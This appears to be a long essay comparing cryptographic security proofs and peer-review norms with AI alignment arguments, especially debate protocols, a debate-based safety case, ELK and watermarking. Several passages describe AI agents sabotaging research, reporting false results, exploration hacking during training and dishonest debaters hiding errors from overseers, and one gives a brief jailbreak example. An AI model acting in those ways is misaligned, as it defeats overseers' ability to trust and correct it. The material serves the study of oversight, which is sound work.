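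Specialists are less optimistic about security proofs. In *How Hard Can It Be to Formalize a Proof?*, Dupressoir, Hülsing and colleagues (2025) formalised CryptoBox, a widely used way of combining public-key and symmetric encryption, three times in EasyCrypt. They start from the premise that writing machine-checkable proofs is still prohibitively complex in many interesting cases. They are experienced EasyCrypt users, and CryptoBox is a small scheme compared with ML-KEM.

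### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Bernstein expects more cases in which a paper's theorem is wrong and the computer has checked a slightly different one. Such mismatches are easy to introduce with a proof assistant. Lean, for example, defines division by zero as zero. If a theorem concludes that c = a/b, a mathematician infers that b is not zero, but in Lean the conclusion also holds when b and c are both zero. To rule out that case, the author must state separately that b is not zero.

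To address this in the Goppa paper, he put each theorem's original wording above its two formal versions and added annotations, so that a reviewer can compare them without turning pages. This took 25 pages, while the paper's theorems and written proofs take up five and a half. A skeptical reader has to go through all 25 pages, and no tool can do it for them.

Shared libraries can reduce the work of checking definitions, since many readers examine the same text. *ArkLib* is a Lean library for proofs about short proofs of computation, the kind to which the Fiat–Shamir method applies. Its plan, Verified zkEVM's *Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean*, lists general theory of codes and polynomials alongside several named protocols. But a mistake in a shared definition spreads to everyone who uses it. The LPZK formalisation inherited its faulty model of zero knowledge this way.

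### Proofs written by AI

Bernstein guessed that by 2030 automatic tools would do most of what he had done by hand. Much of that had happened by 2026. *VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, presents a protocol that adds zero knowledge to a family of short proofs of computation, with a formal proof of its security in Lean. The AI models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 produced most of the formalisation under human supervision. The paper's four authors include Ron Rothblum, who had helped to break Fiat–Shamir the year before.

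Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't need to trust the models for those, but they do need to know that the Lean statements match those in the paper. Dalal and colleagues say that nothing formally guarantees this and that people must audit it, so they wrote a separate document setting out the formal statements. Reviewers of VEIL can skip the proofs, which used to be the slow part, and spend their time on the definitions, where the LPZK model went wrong.

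AI also adds to a worry Bernstein had about automation in general. A tool that proves steps no human has thought through may stumble on a bug in the proof assistant and exploit it. The user, who wants the result to be true, has little reason to look closely. Bernstein reduced this risk by proving the Goppa theorems in two unrelated systems, which took him 12 extra days. If a model writes the proofs, using a second system should take much less time.

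Good venues already publish work on machine-checked proofs. Crypto 2024 accepted the ML-KEM proof, and the association that runs the conference hosts the proof files, so anyone can rerun the check. Asiacrypt accepted the CryptoBox study in 2025, and the association's journal published the attack on LPZK. In all three papers, the formal proof is the subject. Bernstein wants ordinary papers, with a new scheme and a new theorem, to routinely include a checked proof, and as far as he can tell this is still much rarer.

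## What conferences tell their referees

The guidelines that cryptography's main society gives its referees do not mention proofs, although cryptographers usually expect a paper that proposes a scheme to contain one. Koblitz and Menezes write that anyone who proposes a new protocol without a proof should expect "sharp criticism and rejection". Bernstein goes further and would like every new theorem to reach referees with a machine-checked proof.

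### When a proof became expected

Koblitz and Menezes date the central role of proofs to roughly the late 1990s, some fifteen years after Goldwasser and Micali's paper. Rogaway's memories explain part of the delay. When he and Bellare arrived at IBM, their colleagues were following what the two came to call the two-hat approach. The same researchers who wrote elegant papers for theory conferences designed or attacked real systems by intuition, without writing definitions.

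The first questions Rogaway received at IBM were about Kerberos, a login service. He went to see Jeff Schiller, a leading figure behind it, and told him that the problem Kerberos solved had no foundation and that it might be trivial to break even with semantically secure encryption. Rogaway thought he had been cordial, but Schiller apparently called Micali, Rogaway's former supervisor, to ask what kind of lunatic he had trained.

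Bellare and Rogaway thought Kerberos was too complex a starting point, so their 1993 paper defined security for a simpler case, in which two parties already share a key and want a fresh one for each session. The definition is a game in which the adversary reads and delivers every message between the parties, and each party may run many sessions at once. The adversary can also obtain a session's key, or take over a party and learn all its secrets. It then picks a session, receives either that session's real key or a random one, and must tell which it received.

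The rules have to exclude trivial wins. If Alice's third session is talking to Bob's fifth, the adversary must not be allowed to obtain the key from Bob's session and then take the test on Alice's. The definition must therefore state exactly which sessions are partners, which earlier papers on such protocols had left vague.

The paper took years to catch on, though researchers have since used its model to analyse or improve Kerberos, SSH and TLS. Rogaway writes that theorists thought the problem alien and uninteresting, and practitioners felt the same way about definitions and proofs. In 2004, he wrote that the two groups attended different conferences and that neither thought the other had much to say. He blamed part of the gap on the early habit of stating everything in terms of polynomial time. Bellare's dating of the change is similar to that of Koblitz and Menezes. He wrote in his lecture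 notes from the late 1990s that only theoreticians had known much about provable security a few years earlier, and that this was changing.

By 2004 Rogaway had estimated that roughly half of the papers at the top conferences were on provable security, close to his 2016 estimate for the whole field. He did not explain how he got either figure. A share of about half is compatible with the claim that new protocols need proofs, because papers that attack a scheme or speed up a program have no security claim to prove by reduction.

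These are the recollections of participants, none of whom is neutral. Rogaway helped create the custom, and Koblitz and Menezes have spent years criticising it. Since they disagree about so much else, their agreement is some evidence that the custom exists, but they offer no counts. Anyone could count how many new schemes in each year's published proceedings came with a proof. Testing whether referees reject schemes for lacking one would be much harder, because conferences keep rejected submissions confidential.

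### The written guidelines

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs Crypto, Eurocrypt, Asiacrypt and four more specialised conferences. The two-page IACR (2011) guidelines for reviewers mostly concern confidentiality, conflicts of interest, anonymity and plagiarism. They ask reviewers to judge a paper foremost on "its overall quality and merit as a scientific publication" and to justify their recommendation. They leave any further criteria to the editor or program chair who assigns the paper. Neither these guidelines nor the IACR (2014) guidelines for authors mention proofs.

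The criteria are in a much longer document, the IACR (2023) guidelines for program chairs. The main criterion is again overall quality. Seven more specific ones follow:

- novelty
- interest to experts
- correctness
- completeness and clarity
- the quality of the presentation
- whether the paper leads in new directions
- whether the final version will meet the conference's requirements

The IACR asks that the technical part of a paper be correct, but does not consider a few minor, correctable errors enough reason to reject an otherwise correct and interesting paper. That is reasonable, since few thirty-page papers are free of mistakes. However, a referee often cannot tell which errors are correctable. The flaw in OCB2's proof, for example, looked tiny at first.

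Under these criteria, a proof is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance. A paper that proposes a new concept may deserve acceptance even if its technical results are not groundbreaking, and the IACR also welcomes papers that expose non-trivial flaws in widely deployed systems. According to the guidelines, however, a completely novel and correct mathematical result may not interest cryptologists.

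Under the guidelines, when reviewers find a small flaw in an interesting paper, the chair can also write to the authors and ask whether they can correct it or fill a "gap" in an argument.

MyHuiban's *Conference Information* (2025) reproduces a description of Eurocrypt 2026 that invites original research on any cryptographic topic, from foundational theory to secure implementation, and sets no condition about proofs. Its one firm instruction to committee members is to stop dismissing papers as more suitable for a specialised conference.

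NIST was more explicit when it called for post-quantum schemes in 2016. General-purpose encryption schemes had to aim for security in the adaptive chosen-ciphertext game with up to 2^64 decryption requests. NIST did not require a proof that a scheme met this definition, but it promised to consider any proof that submitters provided. Every candidate therefore had the same target, and attackers knew what counted as a break. The case of HAWK, which entered a later NIST competition, suggests NIST was right not to rely on proofs alone.

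### Where authors may put the proof

The IACR's guidelines include a model paragraph for calls for papers that limits submissions to 30 pages. Authors may add any amount of supplementary material, but reviewers need not read it and so may miss errors in proofs placed there. The paper should be "intelligible and complete without it". Strictly speaking, a paper whose theorem depends on a proof in the supplement is not complete, but, as Koblitz and Menezes complain, security proofs usually end up there.

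They give an example of what can happen when a proof does not fit. Batch verification checks many digital signatures together, which is faster than checking them one by one. One paper described such a test for a variant of the Digital Signature Algorithm, an American standard. Its authors said they could prove the test sound by the same techniques as before, and added, "Details omitted due to page limits." The test did not check that part of each signature belonged to the right group of numbers, because doing so would have taken a lot of computation. Boyd and Pavlovski used the missing check to break the scheme.

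Conferences held in 2026 had different rules for material outside the main text. The *Call for papers and submission instructions* for SAC 2026 (Selected Areas in Cryptography, a smaller conference that cooperates with the IACR) forbids authors to use the supplement "to defer proofs of the main results", so that readers can verify the heart of the contribution from the paper itself. The *Instructions for authors* for PQCrypto 2026, a conference on post-quantum cryptography, allow "long machine proofs" as separate files, along with data and code, but reviewers need not open these files or read the appendices. FC26's *Call for Papers*, for the Financial Cryptography conference, also lets committee members skip appendices.

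| Conference | Length of the main text | What reviewers may skip |
|---|---|---|
| IACR general conferences (model text) | 30 pages, including references | Any supplementary material |
| SAC 2026 | 27 pages, including appendices but not references | Supplementary material, which may not contain proofs of main results |
| PQCrypto 2026 | 30 pages, without appendices and references | Appendices and separate files, including machine proofs |
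| FC26 | 15 pages, without appendices and references | Appendices |

The *Call for Papers* for ACNS 2026, a conference on applied cryptography and network security, uses nearly the same wording as the IACR but omits "complete", so submissions need only be intelligible without the supplement.

SAC's rule would have stopped the batch verification paper only if referees had counted the omitted claim as a main result. The same is true of the OAEP paper's remark about chosen-ciphertext attacks. The rule also makes long proofs hard to publish at SAC, because the definitions, the scheme, the proof and everything else must fit in 27 pages. Authors with a 40-page proof would have to submit to a journal or find a shorter argument.

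PQCrypto's exception for machine proofs makes sense, since no referee would learn much from reading thousands of lines of EasyCrypt. But if the formal definitions are in the same file as the proof, a referee who skips the file never sees the exact statement that the computer checked, and that statement is where the LPZK proof went wrong. Authors could avoid this by printing the formal theorem and its definitions in the paper, as Bernstein did for Goppa codes.

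Some conferences also examine code and data separately. According to IACR's *EUROCRYPT 2026*, an artifact review committee checks that such material runs and produces the outputs needed to compare it with the paper. The committee has a higher standard for material that is documented well enough for others to extend. A machine-checked proof could easily pass the first test, because the checker either accepts it or does not, and the flawed LPZK proof would have passed too.

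### How much time a referee has

The IACR recommends that each committee member review 15 to 25 submissions, and advises chairs to warn members that the job takes at least two to three full weeks. Someone who spends three weeks of eight-hour days on 25 papers has about five hours for each. In that time they have to read up to 30 pages, write a report, consider the authors' reply and discuss the paper with other reviewers.

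Crypto 2022 received 455 submissions and had a committee of 72. At the customary three reviews per paper, each member had about 19 papers, in the middle of the recommended range. Members may pass papers to outside reviewers but remain responsible for the reports, and 435 outside reviewers helped that year. Some proofs therefore probably got a longer reading than the average of five hours suggests. But the IACR asks only that at least one of the three reviewers be an expert on the subject and at least one a relative outsider. If the only expert misses an error, the other two are unlikely to find it.

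Referees also have limited time. SAC 2026 allowed 45 days between its submission deadline and its decisions, PQCrypto 66 and Eurocrypt 119. Two checkers spent nearly a month on a single result, Anthropic's attack on a shortened AES.

Koblitz and Menezes think the incentives are a worse problem than the deadlines. Committee members also have to publish, and prestige comes from writing papers rather than reviewing them. They are not surprised that most researchers would rather work on their own papers than wade through somebody else's long reduction. They say journals have the same trouble, with editors finding it increasingly hard to get anyone to write a detailed report on a cryptography paper.

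A referee who finds a hole in a proof also has no reliable way to warn the next conference. The IACR encourages but does not require authors who resubmit a rejected paper to include their answers to the earlier reviews, and these answers go into the supplementary material. The new referees don't see the old version or the old reports. The sample answers in the guidelines respond to a complaint that a paper is incremental and a report of a typo, not to a hole in a proof.

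Meanwhile, the number of papers has grown. Eurocrypt 2006, which accepted the triple encryption paper, chose 33 papers from 198 submissions, according to MyHuiban. Asiacrypt 2025 accepted 144 papers. Koblitz and Menezes report that the field's main preprint archive received fewer than four papers a week in 2002 and 24 a week in 2018. By about the end of October 2026, Cryptology ePrint Archive's *All papers in 2026* (2026) listed 2,682 papers, or roughly 60 a week. Not all of these go to conferences, but if anyone reads them, it has to be the same specialists.

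In the minutes of its October 2025 board meeting, the IACR (2025) reported that the archive's editors had rejected half of the latest round of submissions because AI had produced them. Such papers were becoming harder to recognise at a glance. The board considered making authors disclose their use of AI, asking established researchers to vouch for newcomers, and opening a separate section for AI-generated papers. It concluded that human authors must answer for everything they submit, and that rules about a paper's quality are easier to enforce than rules about its origin.

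A requirement that proofs be machine-checked would be a rule of this kind, because an editor could run the checker without knowing who wrote the proof. Someone would still have to read the definitions, and current models can produce those in large numbers too. The minutes record no discussion of such a requirement, although Halevi, who had proposed proof-checking tools twenty years earlier, was at the meeting. The IACR may make larger changes to its system. At a strategic meeting during Eurocrypt 2025, it asked a working group to survey the community about the publication and conference model and to draft a new one for members to vote on (IACR, 2025).

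### What machine-learning conferences ask

Many alignment papers appear at the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose rules cover all of machine learning. NeurIPS makes authors fill in a checklist and rejects submissions that lack one. In the 2025 version, authors state whether each theoretical result comes with "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof". They may put the proof in the supplementary material, but the organisers encourage them to sketch it in the main text. For experiments, authors state whether readers have enough information to reproduce the main results, and whether the paper reports error bars or another measure of statistical significance. They may answer no if they give a reason.

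NeurIPS has a more explicit written rule about proofs than the IACR does, but it applies only to papers that state a theorem. A paper that claims a system is safe can rest entirely on experiments, and NeurIPS's questions about experiments were written for ordinary measurements, such as how accurately a model classifies images.

Suppose developers want to know whether people can trick a model into explaining how to make a poison. They write 1,000 prompts that try to do so, and the model refuses every time. If the prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, since a model that failed at that rate would fail at least once in 95% of such tests. The developers can report this limit, describe how they chose the prompts and publish their code. They can then truthfully answer yes to every checklist question about experiments.

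An attacker who wants the recipe, however, will try a prompt, read the reply, change the wording and try again, perhaps thousands of times and perhaps using another AI model. Because these prompts are not chosen at random, the figure of 0.3% does not limit how often the attacker succeeds. The same problem arises in cryptography, where a cipher that hides a million random messages may still fail on one that an adversary chooses.

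A referee trained in cryptography would want to know the game before looking at the number: how many attempts the adversary gets, whether it can see the model's internal parameters or only its replies, what counts as winning, and who decides whether a reply was a recipe. Many papers on attacks against AI models answer these questions, and a NeurIPS referee is free to insist on answers, but the checklist does not include them. Its question about safeguards concerns the responsible release of the paper's own data and models.

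These conferences have lately written much more detailed rules about AI. ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 offers two sets of rules for reviewers. Under the permissive one, reviewers may use a language model to understand a paper and to polish a review, but may not ask it about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. For its 2027 conference, ICLR collects an initial report from reviewers. If AI wrote that report, or if the final review differs substantially from it, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation and may reject every paper the reviewer has submitted. Authors must disclose how they used AI, and ICLR holds them responsible for any substantial falsehood that a model introduces. ICLR plans to enforce its rules partly with AI detection tools, though the IACR's board had doubted that rules about where a text came from could work.

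None of these policies specifies what a referee should accept as evidence that a system is safe. The IACR's guidelines leave the equivalent question open too, but cryptographers can do without a written rule because they share definitions. A referee who receives a new encryption scheme already knows the chosen-ciphertext game, and will notice if the paper proves something weaker. Rogaway thinks the main measure of a definition's worth is how many people and papers use it. Bellare and Rogaway's game for session keys had few users at first, and in those years a referee could hardly have faulted an author for ignoring it.

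## An alignment argument built like a reduction: AI safety via debate

Alignment referees have no equivalent of the chosen-ciphertext game to judge papers by. The closest thing is *debate*, a way of training AI systems in which two of them argue before a weaker judge, usually a person. Debate has explicit rules and theorems about who wins. Since 2018 researchers have attacked it, repaired it and proved theorems about the repairs, much as cryptographers did with OAEP.

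Debate is meant to address the problem of *scalable oversight*. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding outputs that people approve of. This works for short answers, but experts can't read every clause of every contract that a model drafts during training, and some outputs are too difficult for any expert to judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so the judge doesn't have to think of either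 point.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

### Checking one number out of sixteen

"AI safety via debate" also gives a theorem, and its example of counting primes shows how the theorem works. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge has time to test only one number.

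1. Alice must split the claim in two. It says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7, and Bob disputes the second half.
2. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second half.
3. Alice says there is one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second half.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

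Alice's two numbers must add up to its previous claim, so if that claim is false, at least one of the two must be false. For all numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge does 100 additions and one test.

The theorem covers every problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an extremely long time. For each such problem, there is a fast judge under which perfect play by both debaters leads to the right answer. The proof takes two sentences, because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem amounts to asking whether the first player can force a win in some game with a simple scoring rule. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at only a few places in the transcript, a number that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

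A cryptographer would recognise the game but little else of the proof format. The theorem describes perfect play, so it guarantees nothing if Bob misses a lie. It contains no reduction and no numerical bound. It also gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which Bob needs because finding the false half means counting the primes. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies only. In their one small experiment, a program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of digits correctly, and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

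### An error that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people with human judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution.

The standard example uses factoring. Suppose Alice claims that 10,403 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and 101, so Alice divides those hundred numbers into ten groups of ten and claims that none of the groups contains a factor. A fast test by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin tells Bob that 10,403 is not prime, but it does not reveal a factor. Bob therefore knows that one of the ten claims is false and has to guess which. The chance of guessing right is 1 in 10, and 1 in 100 after Alice splits the chosen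 group into single numbers. (The factor is 101.)

Bob could easily try all hundred numbers here, but with two secret primes of a hundred digits each, the chance of a lucky guess is about 1 in 10^100. The hardness assumption that protects RSA's users then protects the liar. In this debate the liar does a little work and the honest side has to do an enormous amount, the reverse of the usual arrangement in cryptography.

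Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Alice must write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob can then check the steps using about as much computing power as Alice did, and the judge rules on a single disputed step. The three researchers also checked a central theorem in Lean.

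The difficulty, as Brown-Cohen explains in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that an AI system may reach a conclusion in a fairly short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to produce. If the length grows as the cube of the model's computation, for instance, 10,000 steps of the model's reasoning become a trillion steps for people.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

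In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, now the *prover*, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate repeats on that subclaim until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice's payoff depends on how far off Bob was.

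In the 10,403 example, Bob doesn't know which group contains the factor, so it gives each of the ten claims a probability of 90%. If Alice doesn't know either, picks a group and says that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, for an average gain of zero. Alice therefore no longer benefits from hiding an error that it cannot find itself. Alice also receives a small initial reward for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the original claim, which a liar does not get if Bob estimates well.

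The new rules put an honest Alice at a disadvantage. Suppose a correct argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right. Bob can give each step a probability of 99%, which implies that the conclusion is only 37% likely. Alice knows that the conclusion is certain, but can only point to an error of one percentage point in any step. The theorem therefore assumes *stability*, which means that if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than half of ε. A conclusion that depends on a majority of 100 independent pieces of evidence easily meets this condition, because it stays almost certain when each piece is 99% likely.

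Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things:

- *Completeness*: if Alice can answer all the subclaims and the argument is stable, an honest Alice earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average, where n is the length of the question in bits. This is true for any Bob.
- *Soundness*: for every Alice there is a Bob, not too much larger than Alice, that limits Alice's average payoff to about p/n, where p is the share of questions Alice answers correctly. This part does not need stability.

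An honest Alice therefore earns more than one that often lies. If training reaches the game's equilibrium, in which Alice does as well as it can against the best possible replies, Alice answers more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of the questions correctly.

This looks much more like a security proof. The limits on Bob are relative to Alice's computing power, the soundness half covers every Alice, and the proof constructs Bob by repeatedly running Alice, as a reduction runs an adversary. But a cryptographer used to concrete bounds would put numbers into the theorem. For Alice to be right on 90% of questions, ε must be 0.025. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the theorem then splits each claim into at least 8/ε = 320 subclaims. Its limit on Bob's size contains the factor 2^640, which the proof can treat as a constant because it does not grow with the question. No computer could run a Bob of that size,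 although a trained Bob might be far smaller than the proof allows.

The theorem says that for each Alice there exists a good Bob, who may depend on Alice. The proof constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the truth and correcting them, but as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody has the truth to compare them with. Bellare's HMAC proof also relied on a program that exists but that nobody knows how to find, which made one of its assumptions stronger than it looked. In debate, finding Bob is left to training.

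A footnote in the paper's revised version acknowledges an error in the main theorem of the first preprint. The revision is still not fully consistent, as a referee would notice by comparing the main text with the appendix. The main text allows Alice an error rate of 4ε, but the proof in the appendix uses slightly different parameters and ends at 5ε, and the appendix has 2^960 where the main text has 2^640. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are.

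### A bound that covers every liar

The next protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the proof format. Bob again chooses the subclaim, but can now do so at random.

Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published studies on some question support its position, and that 66 of them do. If in fact most do not, no more than 49 support it, so Alice has lied about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance of finding a lie is at least 17 in 66, or about one in four. Bob can do this without knowing anything about the studies. If Alice had said that exactly 50 studies support its position, a single lie would be enough, and Bob's chance of finding it would be only 1 in 50. Bob may therefore object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

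Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ. It is 4 when two thirds of a large group supposedly agree, and 50 in the second case. If the sensitivity of Alice's arguments must stay below a limit ρ at each of d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice does. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates catch a liar with 99% probability. Checking every branch would require the judge to answer about 9.5 billion (99^5) questions.

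They also proved that no method that only asks the judge questions can do much better, because any reliable one needs on the order of ρ^d questions on such an argument. In a mathematical proof with 10,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 10,000 and random checking saves nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already suggested that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for claims of this kind.

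| Part of the proof format | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Alice and Bob argue, and the judge picks a winner | Alice profits from errors in Bob's probabilities | Bob samples one of Alice's subclaims at each level |
| Adversary | A perfect player with unlimited computing power | Any Alice, on average over questions | Any Alice, on every question |
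| Assumption | Both play perfectly | Honest arguments are stable, and training finds a good Bob | Honest arguments have low sensitivity |
| Reduction | None | Builds Bob from Alice, but nobody can run the construction | None needed, since Bob's strategy is explicit |
| Bound | None | Explicit, but far too large to use | Catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d |

All three theorems also treat the judge as an *oracle*, a box that returns the right answer to any question simple enough to put to it. This idealisation plays the same role as the random oracle. If real judges made random mistakes on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of 4,700 debates, and a liar might lose only about five more. Telling them apart would take far more debates, or several judges voting on each question.

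Cryptographers have also begun to work on the problem. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi of MIT object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which argues for the truth. They show that one untrusted model is enough if the conclusion would still hold when a small share of the judge's answers were wrong. They state which of their protocols are secure against any cheating model and which are secure only against one with limited computing power. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines debate in the same way, with an error rate for any cheating prover limited to q queries and time t.

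*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses another technique from security proofs. Its protocol returns the model to a saved earlier state before each question, as some reductions do with an adversary. A developer can do this in practice because a model is a file. The test used 50 images of handwritten digits, chosen because they satisfy the protocol's assumption. The paper acknowledges that on tasks this simple, the checker could have estimated the answer by sampling, without a model's help.

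### What training produces

A reduction takes the adversary as given, so the CBC-MAC theorem holds without anyone having to train a forger. The sender and receiver run short programs printed in the paper. In debate, both players are trained neural networks, and the 2018 and 2025 theorems guarantee good results only if training finds good strategies.

One experiment suggests that it may not. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two models in prover–estimator debate on questions about passages of several thousand words. Both players started as copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, and larger models judged the final subclaims. Over up to 100 rounds of training, Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, since the theory requires the estimator to adapt to the prover. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's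 weaknesses or no longer conveyed anything useful.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. One tiny model trained briefly cannot establish that, and in their untrained baseline the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. The result does not contradict the theorem, which describes the game's equilibrium but does not show whether ordinary training reaches it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should therefore be central to any theory of scalable oversight.

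Experiments without this kind of training are more encouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports three studies in which human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after listening to a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. However, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive findings come from settings where the judge is not allowed to see the reference material. Debate helps these judges partly because the debaters can quote the text.

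Li and colleagues' result narrows the gap between debate and cryptography, but only when debate is used to check answers. A company could run their protocol on each important answer before acting on it, and the bound would hold for any Alice, however it was trained, because Bob's part is an ordinary program. If the protocol is instead used to supply training rewards, it can remove the incentive to lie, but somebody still has to show that a model trained this way is honest when nobody runs the check.

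### The safety case

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to write down the whole argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) describes an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In the sketch, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. Debate continues during deployment, and the company keeps retraining the agent on the results.

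The argument has four main claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well; playing well means being right in all but a small share of cases; that share stays small during deployment; and the errors that remain cannot cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues break these down and name the evidence each part would need:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Good strategies exist that realistic models could play | A proof | Theorem, if honest arguments are stable |
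| Training has settled | Rewards have stopped rising, and outputs look reasonable | Measurement |
| It has settled on the best strategies | A guarantee that the model has not avoided better ones | No known method |
| Avoidance by the model is the main obstacle | Left blank, "mostly a hunch" | Guess |
| Debate gives the same answers as examining every possible argument | A proof | Theorem, if honest arguments are stable |
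| Real research questions are stable | Left blank | Open question |
| People judge the final subclaims well | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Measurement, still to do |
| The error rate does not drift | Continuous retraining | Argument from the design |
| The remaining errors are harmless | Isolation, resets and extra checks | Argument from the design |

The third row is the weakest. A model might never try certain strategies during training, so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. The rest of the argument depends on this not happening, much as a security proof depends on a hardness assumption. But factoring is a precise problem that people have attacked for decades, and nobody has yet defined exploration hacking precisely enough to attack in the same way. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting it, such as training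 Bob further against a fixed Alice and watching whether Alice's reward falls. They call the lack of a guarantee against it a major gap and don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument from their sketch.

The last two rows involve arithmetic. If one bad decision causes a loss of at most one unit and the company retrains after every ten decisions, the total loss over 10,000 decisions is in theory around 1,000 units, ignoring constant factors. Over a million decisions it is around 10,000, so the loss per decision falls from a tenth of a unit to a hundredth. This assumes that the training signal is perfect. Buhl and colleagues also assume, as a cryptographer would, that the agent places its errors where they do the most harm. If it errs in 1% of 1,000 actions, the company must show that no ten actions can together cause a disaster.

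The company would use a paper only if it passes every one of several debates. If each debate misses a serious flaw 10% of the time, three debates would all miss it 0.1% of the time only if their failures were independent. The same model argues in all three, so a flaw that escapes one debate will probably escape the others.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano took a different approach after the work on obfuscated arguments. In December 2021, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* through the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he had founded. Its method is a game between two researchers. The *builder* proposes a way of training an AI system. The *breaker* describes a situation, consistent with the proposal, in which training produces a system that fails dangerously. The builder then revises the proposal, and the breaker looks for another such situation.

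The running example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. The builder proposes to train the system to answer questions truthfully, using cases in which people know the answer. The breaker replies that the system may instead learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe, which would produce the same answers in every training case. If a thief then put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, such a system would report that the diamond is safe.

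The breaker doesn't have to show that training is likely to turn out this way, only that nothing in the proposal prevents it. This restores some of the universality that the debate theorems lack, because a proposal has to work for every system that training might plausibly produce. But the method resembles the way cryptographers worked before 1982, and the play about Kerberos in which Euripides keeps breaking Athena's designs. The game stops when the breaker runs out of ideas, so a surviving proposal has withstood only the attacks that one group of people thought of, and no theorem covers the rest. The method has mostly been useful for rejecting proposals quickly, before anyone spends money on training.

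### A property that fits the format

Some questions about AI systems do fit the format completely. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed how a company can mark its model's text so that only the holder of a secret key can detect the mark. The mark helps trace AI-generated text, but it doesn't make the model behave well.

In the security game, the adversary sends prompts of its choice, each of which may depend on earlier replies, and must tell whether it is receiving the model's ordinary output or watermarked output. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) explains that security in this game also guarantees quality, since any loss that an efficient program could notice would let the adversary win.

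Suppose the model writes its text in bits and the next bit should be 1 with probability 0.7. Normally the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if the number is below 0.7. Watermarking software instead computes the number from a secret key and the preceding text with a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The holder of the key can recompute the numbers and check whether they match the bits. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, watermarked text always matches, while unrelated text of 100 bits matches with probability 1/2^100.

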